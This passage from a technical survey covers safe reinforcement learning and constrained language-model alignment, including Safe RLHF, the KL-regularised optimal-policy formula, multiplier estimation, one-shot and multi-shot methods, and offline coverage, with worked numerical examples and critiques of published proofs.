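The agent's experience also never extends beyond what the behaviour policy does. The agent can combine familiar actions into a better policy, but if the motor's behaviour policy stays below speed 4, it has no data about speed 10. SOOPER and SBSRL deliberately gather data at the edge of what their existing data covers, which lets them find policies that act in ways the original controller never would.

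Lim and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world with holes in the ice and on balancing a pole on a cart. In the grid world, it outperformed the behaviour policy that supplied its data and learned faster and more steadily than standard Q-learning. It kept the pole more upright than most competing methods with similar returns. It did worse when it had to learn the behaviour policy from recordings of continuous actions. The imitation was imperfect, and some competitors that extrapolated beyond the recordings earned higher returns.

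## How does safe fine-tuning of language models use a formula for the optimal policy?

Safe-Support Q-Learning improves on a known policy by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its value. Researchers who fine-tune language models use the same kind of formula, starting from the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a given multiplier is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp((reward − multiplier × cost)/β) and then rescaled. Because engineers know this form before training starts, they can use it to calculate the multiplier that other methods search for during training. The optimal policy itself remains unknown, because computing it would require scoring every possible answer.

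### Prompts, answers and scores

Most of this work treats each exchange as a single decision. The state is a prompt x, the action is a complete answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes that answer. A reward model scores helpfulness, r(x,y), and a cost model scores harm, c(x,y). The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le d.$$

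Both score models are neural networks that learn from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer that scores z points higher than the other wins the comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 73% for a lead of 1 point and 88% for 2 points.

The budget limits the average cost over all prompts, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Costs can be negative, and Safe RLHF sets the budget at 0. If the answers to nine prompts in ten have a cost of −5 and the answer to the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, well within the budget.

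### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues posed the problem this way in *Safe RLHF* (2023), the starting point for most later work. They asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

Training combined a learned multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. In each round, PPO trained the model on its own scored answers to a batch of prompts, and dual ascent then updated the multiplier. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related dataset of human preferences, also used this method.

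Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training. They started from Alpaca-7B, an assistant with 7 billion parameters, and produced the models Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. Training on single overall preferences improved harmlessness significantly less than their method did. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset, also found that separate labels with a multiplier clearly beat a single preference. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text.

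The multiplier can oscillate, as in other forms of dual ascent. Each update also requires a large model to generate a new batch of answers, and the average cost of those answers is a noisy measurement.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the multiplier λ is fixed, and let s(x,y) = r(x,y) − λc(x,y) be the combined score. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\big(s(x,y)/\beta\big)\Big].$$

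Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a short proof that this policy is the best one. Taking logarithms of the definition shows that s equals β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, then for any policy q and any prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi_\lambda).$$

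The first term on the right does not depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique maximizer.

The formula shows how the KL penalty broke the tie in the two-action example, where the reference policy played A and B equally often and β was 0.1. At λ = 1.085, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(−0.85), or about 0.43, and leaves B's unchanged. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the policy plays A 30% of the time.

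The optimal multiplier depends on β and on the reference policy. If the reference policy chooses A with probability 0.1, the multiplier falls to about 0.865. If β is also raised from 0.1 to 1, the multiplier is 0, because the KL penalty alone keeps the policy at p = 0.23. That policy leaves part of the budget unused and earns less than the 0.3 that the budget allows. The formula gives the optimum of the penalised problem, which can differ from the best policy within the budget.

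Z is a sum of two terms when there are two actions, but with 50,000 possible tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and answers of 100 tokens, the sum has about 10^470 terms, so nobody can compute the probabilities exactly. However, the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not involve Z, and neither does the cost estimate that determines the multiplier.

### Calculating the multiplier from samples

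Putting π_λ back into the Lagrangian removes the policy from the problem and leaves a function of the multiplier alone, called the dual function:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda d.$$

The optimal multiplier is the value of λ ≥ 0 that minimises D. In the example, D is 0.300 at λ = 1, 0.292 at 1.085 and 0.303 at 1.2. The minimum equals the optimal policy's reward of 0.3 minus its KL penalty of 0.008, as strong duality requires.

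The slope of D is the budget minus the expected cost of π_λ, and its curvature is the variance of the cost divided by β. The curvature is never negative, so the expected cost can only fall or stay level as the multiplier rises. An engineer can therefore find the multiplier as follows:

1. Sample several answers per prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. For a trial multiplier, weight each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), rescale the weights for each prompt to sum to 1, and calculate the weighted average cost.
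3. Raise the multiplier if this cost is over budget, lower it if it is under, and repeat.

In the example, a search between 0 and 2 would try 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625, which narrows the range to between 1.0625 and 1.125. The search reuses the same scored answers at each step and requires no training.

The calculation relies on strong duality, so the proofs assume that a strictly safe policy exists. Wachi, Tran and colleagues argue in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) that such a policy is easy to obtain for a language model, since the model can refuse anything that might be unsafe. This is more plausible for a language model than for a walking robot, provided the cost model recognises refusals as safe. If no policy can meet the budget, the weighted cost stays above the budget at every multiplier, and the search for a multiplier runs to the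 end of its range.

Sampling too few answers per prompt can bias the cost estimate. Suppose an engineer samples only two plays at a time in the two-action example. A quarter of the pairs contain only A, and no reweighting can lower their cost below 1. Half contain one of each, so the estimated cost is 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the true probability that π_λ plays A. The estimate meets the budget of 0.3 when p is 0.1, at a multiplier of about 1.22. The resulting policy would play A a third as often as it should, and sampling more pairs would not correct this.

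Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. But one part of their error bound grows exponentially with 1/β. For scores between −1 and 1, a multiplier of at most 2 and β = 1, keeping that part below 0.1 would take about 670 billion answers per prompt, compared with the 20 used in their experiments.

### One-shot alignment

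*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the multiplier first and then trains the language model once. It sets the budget relative to the reference model, so the new model's average safety score (the cost with its sign reversed) must exceed the reference model's by a margin b.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine the absolute level of a learned cost, so adding 5 to the cost of every answer to one prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This shift could push a model over a fixed budget, but it does not change the margin, because it raises the new model's cost and the reference model's equally. However, the margin is a weak measure of absolute safety, since a model can improve on a very harmful reference model and still be harmful.

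For the training step, Huang and colleagues use the formula again. For two answers y₁ and y₀ to the same prompt, Z cancels and

$$s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_0)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_0|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an earlier method for training on human preferences, uses this relation to replace reinforcement learning with supervised learning. It adjusts the model until the right-hand side predicts which answer people preferred. Huang and colleagues generate the preferences with a program instead. If one answer leads by 2 points on the combined score, the program labels it the winner with probability 88%.

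Their main test used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, β = 0.1, Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, and a dataset with about 27,000 pairs of answers for training and 3,000 for testing. For each of eight safety margins, they calculated the multiplier from 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each, then trained a model. The table compares the predicted gain in average safety score with the measured gain on test prompts.

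| Multiplier | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions are good for a calculation made before any training. Six of the eight lie within the measured interval, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. For the three largest margins, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, so the trained models may have fallen slightly short of it.

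The estimate of the multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, at least for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins, which matches the bias in the two-action example.

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the trained models with the original one. At any given level of helpfulness, their models were the safest of those tested, which included Beaver-v1 and models trained with DPO on helpfulness or safety alone. Training their models took about 15 hours on one mid-range graphics processor. Dai and colleagues did not report the running time of Safe RLHF, but Huang and colleagues estimate that it takes 40 to 60 hours on a more powerful processor.

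A second version of the method, PECAN, needs no reward or cost model. It first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety directly on human preferences, then scores each answer by how much each model's training changed the answer's log-probability. PECAN did slightly worse, mainly because those log-probabilities didn't accurately measure what people prefer.

### How accurate do the scores have to be?

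Huang and colleagues used the same cost model to train their models and to produce the safety measurements in the table. The close match therefore supports the calculation but does not show that the cost model measures real harm. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged most safe responses as unsafe.

Huang and colleagues do prove a limit on the damage from inaccurate scores. Let ε be the typical error in the difference between the safety scores of two reference answers, measured as a root mean square. The final model then misses its safety margin by at most

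$$\frac{1+\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt2}\,\varepsilon,\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigg[\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^{2}\bigg],$$

where M also averages over prompts. M grows as the new policy moves away from the reference policy. If the new model gives only answers of a kind that the reference model writes 1% of the time, M is 100, and a typical error of 0.1 could become a shortfall of 0.78. If the reference model writes them once in 10,000 times, the limit rises to 7.1.

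The reason is that ε is an average error over the reference model's answers, while training favours the answers with the highest scores. A cost model might be accurate on ordinary answers but wrongly score a rare kind as very safe. This would barely change the average error, but the new model might write such answers most of the time. A larger β limits this effect by keeping the new model closer to the reference policy, but it also lowers the reward.

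### Helpfulness first, safety second

Wachi and colleagues split the formula in two. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the optimal policy can also be written as

$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)}_{\text{training for helpfulness}}\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda^* c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

An engineer can therefore train a model for helpfulness with a KL coefficient of β, then train it for safety with a coefficient of β/λ*, using the helpful model as the new reference policy. Wachi and colleagues call this method SACPO. In theory, the order of the two steps doesn't affect the final policy.

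The two steps can use different data and algorithms. DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. A company could also do only the safety step, starting from a public model already trained to be helpful.

In the two-action example with β = 0.1, the first step produces a policy that plays B only once in about 22,000 plays. The second step multiplies A's weight by exp(−10.85), which restores the right balance if the arithmetic is exact. In practice, a small error in how the network represents such rare actions could shift the result.

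SACPO also does not calculate the multiplier. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ and compared the resulting models. P-SACPO, a version that needs less computation, trains one safety model with a deliberately large multiplier and averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. If engineers could instead average the logarithms of the two models' answer probabilities and rescale, they would get exactly the optimal policy for a smaller multiplier. With β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.01, as in the experiments, the large multiplier is 10, and an equal mixture would be optimal for a multiplier of 5. Averaging parameters only approximates this, but it tends to work well when both models come from the same original model.

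The theoretical guarantees depend heavily on accurate scores and a good multiplier. The bounds on lost reward and excess harm contain the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines errors in the two scores and in the multiplier. For Γ = 0.1, the factor is 7.4 at β = 0.1 but nearly 500 million at β = 0.01, the value Wachi and colleagues used when they trained for safety first. The proof also assumes that both scores are linear functions of known features. The bound on lost reward is loose, because it does not shrink to zero even with perfect scores and the right multiplier.

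The experiments again used Alpaca-7B, with more than 30,000 expert comparisons. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original, judging helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Wachi and colleagues used separate prompts because, in early tests that used the same prompts for both, safe models received higher helpfulness ratings than people thought they deserved.

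Training for helpfulness with DPO or KTO, and then for safety with DPO, produced models that were more helpful and safer than those from Safe RLHF. Using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results, and the researchers could not identify why. Reversing the order usually made little difference, but the gap was noticeable at β/λ = 0.01, contrary to the theory. P-SACPO did better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety. Each training step took about an hour on a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

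With only 83 safety prompts, a measured win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. An engineer picks the multiplier by looking at the finished models, so SACPO lets the engineer choose a trade-off between helpfulness and safety but doesn't guarantee that the chosen model meets a particular budget.

### Choosing among finished answers

The formula can also guide a model without further training. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), calculates the multiplier from samples and then uses r − λc to choose between answers. The simplest version, Best-of-N, generates N answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Pandit and colleagues did much the same with a fixed penalty.

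The researchers tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters that had already had basic training as assistants. The reward and cost models were trained on the BeaverTails data. The researchers calculated the multiplier from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and chose a value near the top of the range of results as a precaution. Resampling accounts for chance variation among the prompts, but not for users who ask about things the prompts don't cover.

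The table gives the results for Llama with different budgets when the program chose the best of 20 answers.

| Cost budget | Multiplier | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | – |

The measured cost stayed within every budget for which a multiplier existed. The multiplier rose sharply near a budget of −4.5, as the upper bound from the safety gap would suggest, because almost no policy could stay below that budget. At −5, even choosing the safest of the 20 sampled answers for each prompt would have exceeded the budget on average. More samples per prompt might include safer answers, so this limit applies to choosing among 20 and may not apply to everything the model could write.

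Chittepu and colleagues say that the multiplier solves the constrained problem exactly for methods that choose between complete answers. This is strictly true only if the program picks answers at random with the formula's weights, but Best-of-N always takes the answer with the top score. In the two-action example at λ = 1.085, B scores slightly higher than A, so the best of 20 plays would be B all but about one time in a million, and the agent would be safe but get almost no reward. Picking one of the 20 plays at random with the formula's weights would give A about 31% of the time. Scores for real answers vary much more from prompt to prompt, which smooths out the effect and probably explains why the costs in the table follow the budgets so closely.

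On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with Best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Based on scores from separate reward and cost models, it was more helpful than SafeDPO, a supervised alternative to Safe RLHF, and about as safe. With Llama, a multiplier of 0 led to very harmful answers, while a multiplier of 2 reduced helpfulness and barely improved safety. Safe RLHF did best overall, both on these scores and in evaluations by GPT-4o mini.

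This result seems to conflict with Wachi and colleagues' finding that stepwise training beat Safe RLHF, but the two studies used different Safe RLHF models. Wachi and colleagues used the released Beaver models, while Chittepu and colleagues trained their own from newer base models. Neither comparison shows which approach is better in general.

GPT-4o mini's ratings differed little between the multipliers. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate score models, so both seem to reflect overall quality. A judge like this is a poor way to check whether a model meets a safety budget.

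LARA saves the computation needed for training but takes more computation to use, since the model generates 20 answers for each one it returns. It also can't return a safe answer if all 20 are harmful.

### Reweighting one token at a time

A program can instead adjust the next token's probabilities as the model writes. The optimal probability of each token depends on the average of exp(s/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue the answer, which is intractable to compute. Token-by-token methods therefore approximate this average, and Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA's multiplier as only a heuristic for them. In their tests with Llama, all three such methods produced answers that were less helpful but also less harmful than the original model's, according to the score models. The best of the three used a network trained to predict the final score from a partial answer.

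SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), calculates a new multiplier at every token. The paper borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often pursue one main goal and only require other things to be good enough. For each candidate token, SITAlign has a baseline model complete the answer, then estimates the token's long-run value from the completed answer's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. It uses a version of the formula to reweight the candidates. SITAlign applies the safety threshold to each partial answer separately, so unlike in Safe RLHF, safe answers to one prompt cannot offset harmful answers to another.

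To show that a harmlessness threshold makes sense, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7B-β, write 20 answers to each test prompt. A reward model gave the answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers with scores of −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising scores much above −12 would bring little benefit. With a harmlessness threshold, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than that of the leading method that uses a weighted sum of scores.

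Completing a 100-token answer for every candidate, with ten candidates per step, requires at least 1,000 completions. Searching for the multiplier as well would take too long, so SITAlign approximates the dual function with a quadratic around λ = 0 and uses the quadratic's minimum. In the two-action example with β = 1, such an approximation gives a multiplier of 2.19, reasonably close to the correct 1.85. With β = 0.1, it gives about 1,500 instead of 1.085, and the agent would never play A. The error is so large because the dual function is almost straight near zero and bends only close to its minimum.

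## What if the data or the model cannot reach the optimal policy?

A formula for the optimal policy does not help if training cannot reach that policy. The data may lack the actions the optimal policy takes, the network may be unable to represent that policy, or the agent may never try the right actions during training. Many proofs assume that none of this happens, and an engineer who does not know the optimal policy can rarely check this assumption.

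### Coverage

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recordings of past behaviour, such as logs from human drivers. The agent does no harm while it learns, but it can't try an action to see what happens, so it depends on what the recordings contain. Theorists compare the optimal policy's occupancy measure ρ*(s,a) with μ(s,a), the share of recorded steps in which someone took action a in state s:

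$$\kappa=\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

This is the single-policy concentrability coefficient, κ. It is 1 if the optimal policy made the recordings, and infinite if the optimal policy takes an action that never occurs in them. The recordings cover the optimal policy if κ is finite, and a smaller κ means better coverage. A stricter condition requires a small ratio for every possible policy. Logs of careful driving cannot meet this condition because they contain no crashes, but they may still cover the best safe policy.

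If the two-action example again includes action C, with reward 0.25 and cost 0.1, the optimal policy plays A 22% of the time and C 78% of the time, and earns about 0.42. If the recordings contain 10% A, 10% C and 80% B, κ is 7.8. Long tasks are harder to cover. If a driver takes the best turn half the time at each of ten junctions, and cannot rejoin the best route after a wrong turn, one trip in 1,024 follows the whole route, and κ is 1,024.

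Offline safe methods often deal with thin data through pessimism. The agent lowers each reward estimate and raises each cost estimate by a margin of error b(s,a), which is large for actions that seldom occur in the recordings. It then picks the policy with the highest lowered reward among those whose raised cost fits the budget. For one-step decisions, if the margins are valid, the chosen policy π̂ is safe and satisfies

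$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_r(\pi)-2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[b(s,a)\big]$$

for every policy π whose raised cost also fits the budget. This is because π̂ earns at least its own lowered estimate, which is no worse than the lowered estimate for π, and that in turn is at most two margins below what π really earns.

Coverage matters when π is the optimal policy. An action that occurs n times in the recordings has a margin of about 1/√n. With N recorded steps and K actions, the optimal policy's average margin is at most about √(κK/N). For κ = 7.8, three actions and 10,000 steps, this is 0.05, so the agent loses at most about 0.1. With a κ 100 times larger, the agent would need 100 times as many recorded steps for the same guarantee. The optimal policy often uses the whole budget, and its raised cost then exceeds the budget. Proofs therefore compare the agent with a slightly more cautious mixture, as the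 proof for OptPess-LP does.

### What remains without coverage

The inequality still holds when κ is infinite, but only for policies that the data support. If the recordings contain only B and C, the agent can learn to play C every time and earn 0.25. If they contain only A and B, it can earn 0.3. Neither dataset contains evidence that 0.42 is possible.

The recordings have to cover some safe policy, but the agent's safety does not depend on their covering the optimal one. If they contain only A, every policy's raised cost exceeds the budget, so the agent has no policy it can choose.

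### Fine-tuning robots from recordings

Recordings from one setting may not cover another. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a robot's policy on recordings and then fine-tunes it in the new setting. The robots see only camera images, so FOSP also learns a world model that predicts future images, rewards and costs.

In the offline stage, FOSP reweights the behaviour policy π_b that produced the recordings:

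$$\pi(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_b(a|s)\,\Big[(1-u)\,e^{k_1A_r(s,a)}+u\,e^{-k_2A_c(s,a)}\Big].$$

Here u is the estimated probability that the robot will violate a constraint from this state, A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and cost, and k₁ and k₂ are settings. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of fast and slow movements, fast ones have an advantage of 0.5 in both reward and cost, slow ones have −0.5, and k₁ and k₂ are both 2. The new policy then moves fast 88% of the time when u = 0 and 12% of the time when u = 1. An action that π_b never takes keeps a probability of zero, so this stage cannot produce a better movement that the recordings lack.

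Cao and colleagues explain that starting ordinary online training from an offline policy often causes safety violations and a drop in reward, while continuing with the offline algorithm is usually too conservative. Their method, FOSP, freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the robot picks one at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. If the new policy's action has an estimated value 0.5 higher and the sampling temperature is 0.25, the robot takes it 88% of the time. Unlike SOOPER's fallback policy, the frozen policy doesn't take over when costs add up, so a wrong value estimate could lead the robot to choose a harmful action.

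Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five simulated tasks, with a million steps of offline training and half a million online. They report nearly zero cost in both stages. They also trained a real robot arm to plan its movements around unsafe regions, and it adapted to new layouts after a few trials.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already earns high reward but is not safe enough. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models, to robot control. It needs safe recordings and a smaller set of unsafe ones, but no numerical safety score for each action, because people often find it easier to judge which of two recordings is safer than to score each one.

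DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, but two recordings of a robot seldom pass through the same state. PREFINE therefore takes a state from a recording and has the current policy propose an alternative action there. It labels the recorded action as better if the recording was safe, and the proposed action as better if it was unsafe. These labels are often wrong, because a single action in an unsafe recording may be harmless. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons with contradictory labels fell during fine-tuning from about 70% to 62% on a running robot, and from 54% to 38% on a walking robot. An extra term in the loss trains the policy to imitate the safe recordings directly, and performance collapsed without it.

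Across 12 simulated tasks, PREFINE reduced constraint violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while keeping the original policy's reward. It does not guarantee that the new policy stays within the cost limit, because it uses the limit only to sort the recordings into safe and unsafe. For example, a 60% reduction from a cost of 100 would leave a robot at 40, still above a limit of 25. Verma and colleagues also assume that the recordings cover the states around the policy's usual behaviour reasonably well. If the policy does something dangerous in a state that no recording contains, the recordings provide no direct evidence about what to do there.

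### Does a reference model cover every answer?

In language-model training, the reference policy has the same role as the recordings. In their work on last-iterate convergence, Li, Ju and Shroff assume that the reference policy gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability p_min. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, but p_min is still tiny for long answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A fairly predictable answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. With 50,000 possible tokens, the least likely 500-token answer must have a probability below 10⁻²³⁴⁹.

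Some bounds can tolerate such numbers because they depend only on the logarithm. Li, Ju and Shroff limit the optimal multiplier to

$$\frac{2}{\xi}\Big(R_{\max}+\beta\log\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big),$$

where ξ is the margin of a strictly safe policy and R_max is the largest possible score. For ξ = 0.3, R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, a p_min of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ raises the limit from about 7 to about 240. With 10⁻²³⁴⁹, it is about 3,600. These limits are loose but finite.

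The minimum over all answers is also a poor measure of coverage, since most answers are gibberish that no good policy would write. The formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives a better measure. If the combined scores lie between −1 and 1, this policy never gives an answer more than e^(2/β) times as often as the reference policy does. This limit is about 7 for β = 1 and 485 million for β = 0.1, however long the answers are. The KL penalty therefore guarantees that the reference policy covers this optimal policy, but the best policy without the penalty might still depend on answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

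An answer with a positive probability may still not appear in a sample. Huang and colleagues calculated the multiplier for their one-shot method from 128,000 answers. If the reference model writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times, a sample of that size has only a 12% chance of containing one. Some systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. In that case, Li, Ju and Shroff count only the remaining answers as possible, so the "optimal policy" becomes the best one that the filter allows.

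### Policies that the model cannot represent

Strong duality depends on being able to mix policies. Suppose the policy class in the two-action example contains only "always A" and "always B". The best safe policy is then "always B", with a reward of 0. But the dual value, the lowest upper bound that any multiplier gives, is still 0.3, as for the full class, because for every multiplier one of the two pure policies maximises the Lagrangian.

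A training program that adjusts the multiplier would keep switching between the two policies. If the class contained p = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the best safe reward would be 0.25, and the gap would shrink to 0.05. An engineer could also keep both pure policies and run A in 30% of episodes, which would earn the full 0.3 but require storing two models.

A network whose parameters vary continuously can have the same problem. Suppose an action D has reward 0 and cost 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ between 0.01 and 0.99. The policy plays A with probability θ², B with probability (1 − θ)², and D otherwise. To move from B towards A, it must first play D more often. The best safe policy in this class earns 0.027, but the dual value is 0.28.

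Large language models can represent far more policies than this. But fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added parameters, which narrows the class of policies it can reach. Nobody can directly measure how far the best policy in that class is from the formula's optimum.

### Multi-shot alignment

The one-shot method calculates the multiplier as if the model could match the formula exactly, and then trains the model once. If the model falls short, nothing corrects the multiplier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, propose a multi-shot method called CAID. (This is a different team from the one behind FOCOPS.) CAID repeats two steps:

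1. Train the model on the combined score for the current multiplier.
2. Measure how well the trained model meets the constraint, and adjust the multiplier accordingly.

CAID trains the model until it is close to the best it can do for each multiplier, so the measurement reflects what that multiplier produces. Safe RLHF instead changes the multiplier after a small amount of training.

Suppose that in the two-action example the reference policy plays A and B equally often, β is 0.1, and the model can make only half of the change in log-odds the formula requires. The one-shot multiplier of 1.085 would then give p = 0.40 instead of 0.3, a third over budget. A multi-shot method would measure the excess and raise the multiplier to about 1.17, which would make the model play A 30% of the time. If the only available policies were "always A" and "always B", repeating the steps would not help.

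The parameterisation gap, ν, measures how far the model may be from matching an arbitrary policy. At a near-optimal multiplier, the errors in reward and in the constraint are at most on the order of √ν, so a model has to match policies four times as closely to halve the bound. The proof also requires a policy that stays at least Mν below the budget, where M is an upper bound on the size of the scores. Otherwise, the model's closest match to a safe policy might be unsafe.

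Botong Zhang and colleagues also bound the difference between the best reward over all policies and the dual value that the model can achieve. We can infer little about the trained model from this bound alone. For the class with only "always A" and "always B", both values are 0.3, but the best safe policy in the class earns no reward.

Li, Ju and Shroff object that multi-shot methods take a lot of computation because each change of multiplier requires another training run. One-shot training took Huang and colleagues about 15 hours, so ten such runs would take about 150. The runs also solve a non-convex problem only approximately, and an engineer who stops one too early measures the cost of a policy that hasn't finished training.

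### The optimistic primal–dual algorithm

Li, Ju and Shroff want to avoid full training runs without letting the multiplier oscillate. Their optimistic primal–dual algorithm keeps an actual policy and multiplier and, in each round, predicts where both are heading:

1. Predict the next policy by improving the actual policy under the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier from the cost of the last predicted policy.
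3. Go back to the actual policy and update it under the newly predicted multiplier.
4. Go back to the actual multiplier and update it from the cost of the newly predicted policy.

Both policy updates penalize KL divergence from the reference policy, as usual, and also from the current policy. Because the updates to the policy and the multiplier each account for the other's expected change, the multiplier no longer lags behind the policy.

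The simpler version for language models trains the policy with PPO and updates the logarithm of the multiplier using twice the current excess cost minus the previous one. If the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the update uses 0.02, so the multiplier almost stops rising before the model is back within budget. If it rises from 0.06 to 0.10, the update uses 0.14. These updates add up to the total of all past excesses plus the current one. The correction therefore acts as proportional control, like the first term in Stooke and colleagues' PID method, but is applied to the logarithm of the multiplier.

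The main theorem is that, for a policy that can take any form, the distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This distance is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the current one, plus the squared error in the multiplier. With one budget, scores of at most 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is 0.968, so the bound halves every 21 rounds. At β = 0.01, it halves about every 208 rounds. The result applies to the last iterate. Unlike some regularised methods, the algorithm does not pull the multiplier towards zero, so it does not loosen the budget.

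However, the stated rate cannot hold in general. Suppose we measure safety in the two-action example on a scale 100 times smaller, so that playing A exceeds the limit by 0.007 and playing B stays 0.003 below it. The optimal policy does not change, but with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the optimal multiplier becomes about 108. With the theorem's suggested step sizes, the multiplier moves by at most 0.0012 per round. If it starts at 0, it is still below 1 after 500 rounds, but under the theorem, it should be within 0.04 of its optimal value by then.

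The mistake is in an inequality about the sum of three vectors. The inequality fails when two of the vectors cancel. For 1, 0 and −1, it implies that the square of the sum is at least 0.36, but the sum is zero. The last iterate may still converge, but a correct rate would have to depend on how strongly the policy's cost responds to the multiplier.

In their theorem for neural networks, Li, Ju and Shroff assume that some policy in the class is strictly safe and conclude that strong duality holds. However, the class with the harmful action D meets their conditions on the policy class and has a large duality gap. Their proof treats the set of policies as convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, but they assume only that the set of parameters is convex.

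Even where duality holds, the theorem for networks promises only that the model ends up near the solution. The remaining error comes from imperfect updates. If ε is the typical error in the parameters after an update, one part of the bound grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}^{2}}.$$

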